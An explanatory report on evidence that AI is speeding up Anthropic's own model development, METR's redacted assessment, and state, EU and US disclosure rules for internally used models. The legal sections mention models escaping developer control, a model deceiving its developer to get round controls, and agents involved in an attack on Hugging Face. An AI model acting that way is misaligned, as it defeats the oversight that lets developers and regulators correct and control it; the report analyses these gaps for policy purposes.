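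In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code (code accepted into its software). Anthropic has also reported that contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Its engineers clearly work differently now, but some of the extra code may be work that nobody would have bothered to do by hand, such as a separate chart for every experiment, in which case the increase wouldn't bring the next model eight times sooner.

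In September, Anthropic published an index that sorts its research and engineering work into automation levels. At level 4, Claude "leads" the work and people supervise. The share of work at this level rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to rate the work.

The 26% figure is hard to convert into a speedup. If it meant 26% of staff time, and Claude cut that time to nothing, Amdahl's law would limit the speedup to about 1.35x. If Claude mainly led work that nobody would otherwise have done, there might be almost no speedup. But the speedup could also be far above 1.35x, because Claude also helps with the work that people lead.

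Anthropic also reported running roughly 30,000 agents at a time. At the speeds in the earlier example, that many agents might need about 1,000 chips or more than 180,000, depending on the speed, so the number of agents is a poor measure of compute. It is an even worse measure of progress, because agents can run out of useful work, as they did in METR's NanoGPT experiment.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from the same month, reports the number of agent workdays for every human workday. This ratio could double if researchers ran twice as many agents on the same question, even if the extra agents found nothing new. People also had to step in on more than half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. How much time the agents saved on those tasks depends on how long people spent helping, such as two minutes answering a question or two hours repairing the code.

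Counts of agents, code and workdays don't show how capable the models are or how quickly they were improving before. In a September 2026 essay, *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, Ramez Naam looked at results instead of activity and interpreted OpenAI's scores on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, a developer's agents can do much more work without its models becoming much better at research.

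### A staff survey and METR's objections to it

Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports on the dangers of its models. In February 2026 it argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR reviewed this argument in May and agreed with the conclusion, but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish it.

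Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. METR found the sample too small and the answer options too coarse, and objected to how Anthropic had framed the survey. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to questions like these. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", which can matter when few people reply. METR recommended a larger and more detailed survey, along with other measures that would give earlier warning.

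METR objected more broadly that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it. An argument about whether AI can take over research entirely may not cover a company whose researchers all keep their jobs but make progress twice as fast.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it probably wouldn't have if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because its own later tests had shown that Opus 4.6 couldn't do research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating one of them. The lack of public reports is some evidence in this case, because outsiders had been able to use Opus 4.6 for months. It would have meant very little if only Anthropic's staff had been able to use the model.

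Anthropic's February argument relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including the company's internal research tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Most readers therefore couldn't have checked the argument, though METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with Anthropic.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

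METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR released its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included around 15 interviews.

Anthropic gave METR data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and the compute used for each. It also shared benchmark scores for unreleased models, its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model. METR's access was limited, but Luisa Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR got a lot more than it had expected.

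The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how quickly Anthropic's models improved on this benchmark index before and after October 2025. Their scores rose 1.9 times as fast afterwards, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers the uncertainty in only one version of the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's alternative choices gave estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x. An estimate of 1.1x would mean that Anthropic's progress barely accelerated, while 2.9x would mean that it made almost three years of progress in one year.

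METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence that it could not publish. Most of the staff on the project came to believe that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though some disagreement remained. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3x or 3x. The estimate is for well-specified tasks, and METR is less certain about broader, vaguer ones.

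METR had previously thought a clear acceleration was unlikely. Ideas get harder to find, and progress has depended on growing compute, so doubling the rate of progress would normally require a remarkable increase in some other input.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the present acceleration. If research is now going 2x as fast as before, AI accounts for 0.8x of the 1x increase, so AI alone would make research about 1.8x as fast. With the index's figure of 1.9x, the same calculation gives about 1.7x.

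The argument rests partly on ruling out other causes. Anthropic's training compute was growing, but METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez says a hiring spree, a new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it has lasted. METR does think causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025.

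This is plausible, but an argument by elimination depends on considering all the alternatives. Several breakthroughs in a row, or extra compute for experiments rather than training runs, might also sustain a faster pace for a year. METR had internal data to judge such possibilities, but most of its reasoning about the 80% is missing from the public version.

METR also asked staff about their productivity in informal polls on the company's Slack. Those who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

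METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because people answered with little effort and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally faster. A real jump from six to twelve in a few months would be extraordinary.

The interviews suggested that AI mostly helps people with their research and does not yet do much of it alone. METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Outsiders looking for a laboratory without researchers would therefore have missed this acceleration.

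### A threshold at twice the old rate

The difference between 1.7x and 2x matters to Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its rules for handling dangerous models, has a threshold at 2x. By the time it reaches 2x, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its internal AI development closely.

In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also saw a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Markus Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2x. The company considered this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above 2x. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97x from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

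The public version of Anthropic's risk report described the rate of acceleration as "not yet" 2x, so readers couldn't tell whether it was closer to 1.2x or 1.97x. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

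In September Anthropic still reported no sustained 2x acceleration attributable to AI. By early November it was telling investors, in the documents for its planned share sale, that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic already has. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the redacted report.

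Her conclusion depends on how the policy is interpreted. As she describes it, the overall rate must be twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the increase must plausibly come from AI automating research, not from more compute or other inputs. If total progress has to double and AI only has to be the main reason, METR's central estimate meets the threshold. If AI's contribution has to double the rate by itself, the 1.7x or 1.8x calculated above falls short, and Anthropic's September statement could be correct.

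The estimated acceleration also depends on the earlier period chosen for comparison. METR used growth between March 2024 and October 2025 as its baseline, and it warns that Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow. If a fairer baseline were 20% higher, the same benchmark scores would give an acceleration of about 1.6x instead of 1.9x.

### Whether only unreleased models show it

METR's data covered three unreleased models that were better than any the public had seen. The Indian Express reports that they were codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and that Anthropic finished training them in July, August–September and September–October respectively.

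Some readers concluded from these internal models that progress is accelerating in a way public models don't show. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that from public models alone, one could have argued that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise steady pace, but that the internal models rule this out. He also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who goes further and says the acceleration is visible only if you count internal models.

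Mowshowitz rightly points out that when an unusually strong model is the latest one on the chart, nobody can tell whether the jump is a lucky step or the start of a steeper line. Later models settle the question by continuing the steeper line or falling back to the old slope, but Anthropic had kept its strongest later models to itself.

Wildeford's version is too strong, though, because Anthropic had already published an acceleration of 1.7x in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae, METR's figure is higher because METR added newer models that Anthropic had not yet launched. Those models therefore made the existing finding firmer, but they raised the estimate only from 1.7x to 1.9x, a change much smaller than the confidence interval.

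An outsider could still object that Anthropic produced the 1.7x figure using its own index. Fist and Khan reported that Epoch AI's public index showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd says he could not get a clear explanation for the difference. His best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while difficult mathematics drives more of the progress at the top of Epoch's. If so, the public and internal indexes differ partly because they measure different abilities, and they would still disagree if developers released every model.

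Todd would pay more attention to Anthropic's index, because coding agents matter more for a feedback loop in AI research. That is reasonable for someone asking whether AI can speed up its own development, but the index could exaggerate any acceleration in AI overall, since developers may have concentrated on coding.

Public data do show an earlier speed-up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted curves with steady and accelerating growth to four measures of capability, and tested how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures, and attributed it to models trained to reason at length. OpenAI released o1, an early model of this kind, in September 2024, well inside METR's baseline period. The rate that METR calls 1x therefore already includes part of this speed-up.

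### How the older models were counted

Adding unreleased models only to the end of a chart can make a steady line look steeper, because a released model normally appears some time after staff first had it, while an unreleased one can appear as soon as training ends.

This error could make Anthropic's rate of progress appear to rise to about 1.3x even if it never changed. If older models were counted from their release, 105 days after training ended, and the newest from the end of its training, the final year on the chart would contain 470 days of progress in 365 days. For the error to produce 1.9x, the older models would have to have waited almost 11 months for release. If METR counted every model from the end of training, there is no such error.

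The comparison also depends on whether Anthropic held back better models in the earlier period. According to Rodriguez, METR had test scores for every model Anthropic had built. The Indian Express names only one older unreleased model, from 2022, which is too early to affect a comparison that starts in March 2024. Anthropic may have released all its best models in 2024 and 2025, in which case the comparison is fair. If it had an unreleased model in October 2025 that was clearly ahead of its public ones, and METR left it out, some of the gain attributed to the following year happened earlier.

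Neither problem seems large enough to explain the whole result. But a distortion of 1.2x or 1.3x, combined with a slightly low baseline, would bring 1.9x down to the lower end of METR's range.

### How much rests on one index

Most of the quantitative evidence that METR could publish comes from AECI. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4x. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the drop. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which could exaggerate its later gains, or Anthropic's models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

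If the general rate is 1.4x and Anthropic is ahead of it, that would suggest Anthropic uses AI unusually well. A flaw in Anthropic's older scores would suggest that even its pace is closer to 1.4x.

On the index, "twice as fast" means that scores rise by twice as many points a year. This is twice the progress only if a one-point gain is as large, in some useful sense, at high scores as at lower ones. Cunningham and colleagues make the same assumption in the calculation described earlier. The assumption may be roughly right, but nobody can check it for tasks that the benchmarks leave out.

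Benchmarks favour tasks whose answers are easy to check. METR says this could lead it to overestimate progress, since reinforcement learning also works best on such tasks. But METR has also seen evidence that growth on the index sometimes understates growth in real-world effects. It also worries that it has given too little weight to signs that some growth rates have risen again recently.

### What readers can check

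Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. Anthropic let METR publish its highest-level conclusions freely but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

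METR admits that this leaves the public relying on its judgement far more than is ideal. Readers know the result and the main public measurement, but they can't examine the rest of the evidence and reach their own conclusion.

METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to fit it together. Mowshowitz thinks METR is hinting that the redacted evidence is stronger than the visible evidence, but METR's wording is more cautious than that. METR agreed with the 2x estimate after seeing more evidence than outsiders have, which gives people who already believed the estimate some reason to be more confident. People who doubted it still can't find out which interpretation METR chose, or why.

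Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he said an exact account of what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

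His argument is strongest for the details of training methods and weaker for a number such as the share of research that would have been impossible without AI, because a competitor couldn't learn how to do anything from it. Outsiders can't tell how much of the missing evidence is of each kind.

METR's independence gives its judgement some value even without the evidence. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from developers, although they give it free tokens and access to their models. METR also depends on developers to invite it back, but its public criticism of Anthropic's August report suggests that this dependence did not make it timid.

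Anthropic has incentives both for and against reporting that it has crossed the threshold. Crossing it obliges the company to do more about safety and invites scrutiny from regulators. But the company was about to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that its models are improving twice as fast.

If outsiders get to test the three models, either because Anthropic releases them or in some other way, they could check whether the models score as highly as METR's chart requires. They still couldn't test the claim that AI caused the improvement.

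### What the result did to earlier estimates

Many outside estimates had been lower. Mowshowitz says METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. Six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5x or more in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5.

| Estimate | Evidence behind it | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
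|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, for 2026 | An outsider's forecast | 1.15x to 1.3x |
| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 system card | Internal | At least 1.5x |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 system card | AECI, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7x |
| METR, all developers | Index scores | 1.4x |
| METR, Anthropic only | AECI, with unreleased models | 1.9x (1.5x to 2.8x) |
| METR, overall judgement | All the evidence, much of it redacted | About 2x (1.3x to 3x) |

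Some rows measure the speed-up that AI provides and others the total change in pace, so they are not quite comparable. Even so, people with less access generally gave lower numbers. Greenblatt's upper figure is the same as METR's lower one, so his forecast could still be about right.

McCandlish replied the day METR published its assessment. He wrote that he had reached many of the same conclusions, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was "hard to say exactly how much". He promised that the company would share its own analysis of the pace within weeks, including where it stands against its policy.

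Cotra thinks the result is more alarming than the number 2 makes it sound, because AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than that. Her calculation has several steps:

1. A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, software has to supply all of the acceleration.
2. If software had provided two thirds of past progress, it would now have to improve 2.5x as fast for the total to double. If it had provided half, it would have to improve 3x as fast. Cotra uses 2x to 3x to allow for uncertainty about the total and AI's share of it.
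3. If labour and experiments matter equally to software research, and the compute for experiments doesn't speed up, labour has to grow by the square of the desired gain, which gives 4x to 9x.
4. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner. Cotra therefore raises her estimate to roughly 10x.

She notes that this is surprisingly close to the 12x in Anthropic's staff polls. The match is weaker support than it seems, because the polls are poor evidence and small changes to her assumptions change the answer a lot. If labour and compute are harder to substitute for each other than step 3 assumes, even 10x might not be enough to make software improve 2.5x as fast. At a σ of 0.5, no amount of labour would be enough, because the speedup is capped at 2x, as calculated earlier. If METR is right about both the pace and its cause, then either the bottleneck is weaker than a σ of 0.5 implies or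 Anthropic has found ways to get more out of its experiments.

METR looked for such bottlenecks directly and found no evidence of a significant one in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data that would stop capabilities from improving over the next 12 months. This is the closest anyone outside a developer has come to answering the question that divides the economists, but Anthropic redacted the analysis. METR also changed its mind about several of the bottlenecks as it received more detailed information, and says it isn't confident in its view.

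## What the law requires developers to disclose about internal use

METR could measure Anthropic's pace only because Anthropic invited it in, and Anthropic decided how much of the evidence METR could publish. A legal duty to disclose wouldn't depend on an invitation. But most duties in AI law begin when a developer sells or releases a model, so a model that only staff use may trigger few or none of them.

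This approach comes from product safety law, which normally applies once a manufacturer puts a product on the market. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper identify the assumptions behind it, including that development ends before use begins and that the danger comes from use by outsiders. Neither holds for an agent that writes its successor's training code. The agent is being used for development work inside the company, and this could continue for years without the agent being put on the market.

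The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has a typical disclosure rule. When a large developer deploys a new model, it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and their results. To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, unless the access is mainly for development or evaluation. If Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview to its own staff, this rule would not have required a report, however much research the model did. California therefore added separate duties for internal use, and New York and Illinois have since adopted similar ones.

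### California

The internal-use duties in California's SB 53 apply to "large frontier developers", meaning companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model above a compute threshold. A model counts whether or not anyone outside the company can use it. The law also doesn't limit "internal use" to unreleased models, so it apparently covers research by a model that is also on sale. This is closer to Charnock and colleagues' definition of internal deployment, which goes by task, than to the definition that covers only models used exclusively inside the company.

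Each large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the developer reviews risks before deciding to use a model "extensively internally", how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round human oversight. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. These requirements cover procedures, so a reader might learn that staff get a new model only after a review, but not which models staff have now or what they do with them.

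The more specific duty is to report confidentially to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. Cal OES's page for the law, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, links to a secure portal for these summaries.

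How much the office learns from a summary depends on what counts as a catastrophic risk. Under SB 53, it is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
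- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

Faster research isn't on this list. A developer could triple its pace of research and not have to mention it, unless its own assessment treats the faster pace as a cause of one of these dangers. Anthropic's Risk Reports discuss automated research as a possible route to catastrophe, so its summaries may well cover it. But a developer that tests only whether its models can escape or help to build weapons could file a truthful summary without mentioning pace.

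SB 53 also doesn't require the summary to include any figures, such as the share of research that agents do or the compute they use. A developer probably couldn't avoid the duty by assessing nothing, because its framework must cover internal use and the developer must follow that framework. But it has a lot of freedom to decide what an assessment involves.

Members of the public can't obtain the summaries through a records request, and within the office only staff who need the information may see them. The California Legislature reasoned that releasing such documents could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. The office will produce an annual report from January 2027, but SB 53 requires it to cover only safety incidents, in anonymised form.

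It's also unclear whether other parts of government can see the summaries. The office and the state's Attorney General may pass incident reports and employees' reports to the Governor, the Legislature, state agencies and the federal government. Kwon and Casper mention this power when they discuss the quarterly summaries, but the provision doesn't name those summaries.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, and say whether it involved internal use. If lives are in imminent danger, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The term covers only theft of a model or loss of control that causes death or injury, harm on the scale of a catastrophe, and some cases where a model deceives its developer to get round controls. Such deception counts if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk is materially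 higher. The attack on Hugging Face is not known to have injured anyone, so a similar attack would probably count only if the agents had also deceived their developer in this way.

SB 53's new whistleblower protections apply only to employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected when they speak to the authorities, these employees must have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger, or that the developer has broken the law. These conditions exclude an engineer who knows only that research has sped up. California's older whistleblower law still covers other employees who report violations.

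Finally, developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This rule might be hard to apply. For example, Anthropic said publicly that AI was not yet speeding up its research "by a factor of 2" when its private estimate was just below 2x. The Attorney General would have to show that this literally true statement was materially misleading, and Anthropic could reply that it made the statement reasonably and in good faith.

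### New York and Illinois

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses almost the same definitions as SB 53 and also requires developers to send quarterly summaries about internal use to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

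The New York office has somewhat more power than California's. A developer that wants to report less often needs the office's agreement, whereas in California it can set any reasonable schedule itself. The RAISE Act explicitly allows the office to share the summaries with other government bodies and requires it to consider sending them to the state's Attorney General. The office can also make rules, which it might use to ask for more detail, though the Act requires only a summary.

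New York also requires each large developer to file a statement with its name, addresses, main owners and contacts, and to renew it every two years. Operating in New York without one is a violation. The office will therefore have a list of developers, but the Act doesn't require them to list their models.

The RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York State. An internal model is probably covered if staff in Manhattan use it, but probably not if only staff in California use it, on a cluster in Texas.

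New York requires incident reports much sooner than California does, within 72 hours of the developer learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. But according to Kwon and Casper, New York has no whistleblower protections equivalent to California's. From 2028 the office must also report every year to the Governor and legislative leaders. That report can include anything the office considers relevant to the safety of these models, so it might say something general about internal use.

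Illinois requires the most disclosure about internal use. According to Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act*, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly defined catastrophic risk to cover a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment", as California had done. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says that large developers must send summaries of their internal-use assessments to the state's emergency management agency every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. They must also report critical incidents to the agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours.

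Illinois's SB 315 requires an annual audit by an independent third party, whereas California and New York only require developers to describe how they use outside assessors. The audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer if that is later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) says the bill also sets requirements for publishing audit results.

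The auditor must judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. This could include checking whether the summaries match the assessments behind them, which no outsider is currently required to do. The audit doesn't measure research speed, so a developer whose pace had doubled could pass if it had followed its framework and filed its documents.

Federal rules could also replace parts of the Illinois system. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the agency must name any federal requirements at least as strict as the state's on incident reports, risk mitigation or audits, and that developers could then meet the state requirements by complying with the federal ones.

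### The European Code of Practice

The European Union asks most directly about automated research, through the Code of Practice that developers of general-purpose models can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under Measure 7.1, a signatory's Model Report has to describe how the model "has been used and is expected to be used", including in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. Measure 7.3 calls for a high-level description of how the developer will improve the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. The Code also lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, so signatories have to consider it in their assessments.

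A developer that answered these questions honestly would tell European regulators that it was using one model to build another. It could answer with a high-level description, though, and would not have to disclose how much compute it used, how much of the research agents did or how the pace of research changed.

Timing is the bigger problem, because Model Reports are due when a developer places a model on the market. For a purely internal model, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly the developer's general safety framework, plus reports of any serious incidents. Whether the developer must file anything more depends on a disputed question about the Act.

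### Whether the EU Act covers purely internal models

In *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, Matteo Pistillo sets out the arguments on each side of whether the Act covers internal deployment and calls the question open. Much depends on the difference between a model and a system. A system includes the model and the software and connections around it. The Act applies to systems when a company places them on the market or puts them into service, and to general-purpose models when a company places them on the market.

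The case that the Act covers internal *systems* is fairly strong. The Act defines putting a system into service to include supplying it "for own use in the Union", which seems to describe a developer that gives an agent to its staff in Dublin. The Act also applies to "deployers" in the EU, which it defines as anyone who uses a system under their authority, with no exception for the company that built it. Companies outside the EU are covered if people use a system's output in the EU, for example if a developer's researchers in Paris use a training method invented by its agent in California.

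The text gives less support for covering *models*. Article 2 applies the phrase "putting into service" only to systems. Opponents of coverage can argue that lawmakers left models out on purpose, and that a model nobody outside the company can use isn't on any market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

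One of Pistillo's two replies is to read "placing on the market" broadly. The Act defines the phrase partly as supplying something for use in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Other EU rules treat a company's use of goods in its own business as commercial activity, and the European Commission's guidelines give a model "used for internal processes" as an example of placing one on the market. Pistillo admits that this reading stretches the ordinary meaning of the words and leaves little difference between the two phrases.

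His other reply relies on Recital 97, part of the Act's preamble. If a developer builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". An agent can't do much research without tools, access to code and permission to start experiments. A developer that gives it these has built a system, so most models that do internal research would count as placed on the market.

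Pistillo finds this argument more persuasive than the broad reading. But courts can use a recital only to interpret a law, not to override its articles. Recital 97 also exempts a developer from its duties for a model when it uses the model for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights.

A developer would struggle to argue that an internal model was inessential if it sold the successor that model built. It would have a better argument if it kept every successor in-house, so the exception may be strongest for the developers that outsiders know least about.

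Those who argue that the Act doesn't cover internal use can also cite two exemptions for research. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a system before anyone puts it into service. This probably doesn't extend to work the agent does once staff are using it. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a developer builds and uses solely for "scientific research and development". The Act doesn't define that phrase, but Recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately.

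Pistillo borrows from the EU's chemicals law to separate scientific research from product-oriented research. Under that law, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year. The nearest equivalent in AI might be training a small, deliberately flawed model to study how it misbehaves, while making training runs more efficient would be product-oriented. The comparison is imperfect because scientific research can be very large in scale, as at the Large Hadron Collider, and EU data protection law counts privately funded technological development as research. Even so, a general-purpose agent that helps to build commercial models is unlikely to have science as its *sole* purpose.

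If an internal model counts as placed on the market under Recital 97, a signatory should owe a Model Report for it too. Kwon and Casper accept that the Act can cover internal models this way, but they still expect regulators to receive no Model Reports for them, and don't explain how both can be true.

### The federal review and the White House accord

The US government imposes no comparable reporting duty on developers. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, describes a voluntary framework that officials presented to leading developers in August 2026. Under it, a developer can give the government a model for up to 30 days before release. The framework reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined which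 abilities or risks qualify. The administration doesn't plan to publish the framework.

The framework may restrict internal use during the review. Nolan quotes an Axios report that "employees would be limited from accessing models", and says this seems to include the developer's own staff. If so, the restriction would come late, because officials reportedly want models as close to launch as possible. Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview for 42 days before its announcement. The restriction would also discourage developers from volunteering a model that does much of their research. If the model had doubled the pace of research, a developer could lose as much progress in a 30-day interruption as it would once have lost in 60 days.

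The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that President Trump and six technology executives had signed a voluntary White House accord covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor or board member might learn about an acceleration through the accord, but that wouldn't by itself inform the government or the public.

The table compares the main arrangements. The EU penalty comes from Article 101 of the AI Act.

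| Regime | Trigger | What developers report | To whom | How often | Public access | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Internal use by a large developer | Summary of any catastrophic-risk assessment | Office of Emergency Services | Quarterly, or a reasonable schedule the developer sets | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from 2027 | The same, with a link to New York | The same | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Quarterly, or a schedule the office agrees to | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
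| Illinois, from 2027 | Internal use by a large developer | The same, plus an audit from 2028 | Emergency management agency | Quarterly or another reasonable schedule; audit yearly | Audit results, in some form | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU Act and Code | Placing a model on the market; internal use disputed | Model Report, including use in developing other models | European regulators | At market placement, then after material changes | Not in full | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
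| US federal review | Developer volunteers a model | The model itself | Officials from several agencies | Up to 30 days before release | No | None reported |

### Gaps across the regimes

In January 2026, before Illinois passed its law, Kwon and Casper found three gaps that recur in American and European rules. The first is unclear scope. Neither California nor New York defines "extensive" internal use, so a developer can't be sure when experiments with a new model become use that requires a review. This matters less for the quarterly summaries, because that requirement covers internal use, not just "extensive" internal use.

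They also argue that periodic assessments suit products with fixed versions better than internal models, which can change every day. In their example, a developer assesses a system in January, then keeps training it and connecting it to new tools in February. By March it may be much more capable, although no single change seemed important enough to report. The European Code requires an update when a model's abilities change materially, but the developer decides whether a change is material.

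The third gap is that regulators know much less than developers. State offices receive summaries without the underlying data, and Kwon and Casper found no independent way to verify the summaries. They contrast this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site, and with drug trials, where companies submit detailed protocols before testing begins. The audits in Illinois should narrow this gap, depending on how much auditors can see.

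Regulators might overlook an obscure start-up, but they already know that Anthropic and OpenAI train frontier models. With companies like these, the difficulty is knowing what information to ask for.

### One acceleration under every regime

Suppose that on 1 January 2027 a large developer hands most of its research to an unreleased model on its existing cluster. The pace of progress rises steadily and has doubled by 30 June, so the developer makes nine months of progress in six. It has staff in California, New York and Paris, all three state laws cover it, and it has signed the European Code. It has no reportable accidents. It finishes a much better successor on 30 June and releases it 105 days later, on 13 October.

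California would receive summaries around the end of March and the end of June. By the end of March the pace would be 1.5x, but the developer might not be sure of that, since METR still reported a wide range even with about a year of later data from Anthropic. The June summary could mention a large acceleration if the developer treats the acceleration as a catastrophic risk. Otherwise the state might learn only that the developer considers its internal use safe.

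New York would get similar summaries at about the same times. Its office could pass them to other authorities and ask questions if it noticed a change between March and June. The developer's registration would contain no information about the model.

Illinois would also receive two summaries by the summer. Its first audit could not begin before January 2028, six months after the pace had doubled. The auditor might find internal records of the acceleration but would only be required to report on compliance.

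If the Act covers the model, European regulators could learn of the arrangement in January, because the developer would have to submit a Model Report describing the model's use in building other models. If the Act doesn't cover it, they would probably learn in October, from the report on the model's successor. In either case, it is unclear whether the developer would have to state how much faster its research had become.

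Federal officials could learn nothing from their review until about 13 September, and then only if the developer chose to submit the successor. Testing could show that it was unusually capable, but not who had done the research or how quickly.

The public might see a revised safety framework if the developer had to change its procedures. Otherwise, the first required disclosure about the new generation would be the successor's transparency report in October, which would not have to mention the pace of research.

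The developer could also break the law by filing nothing. If it missed both summaries in all three states, and New York and Illinois treated the second omission as a repeat violation, the maximum penalties for the missing summaries would total $10 million. OpenAI has committed to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, an average of more than $10 million every two hours.

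## Proposals for seeing more, and the objections to them

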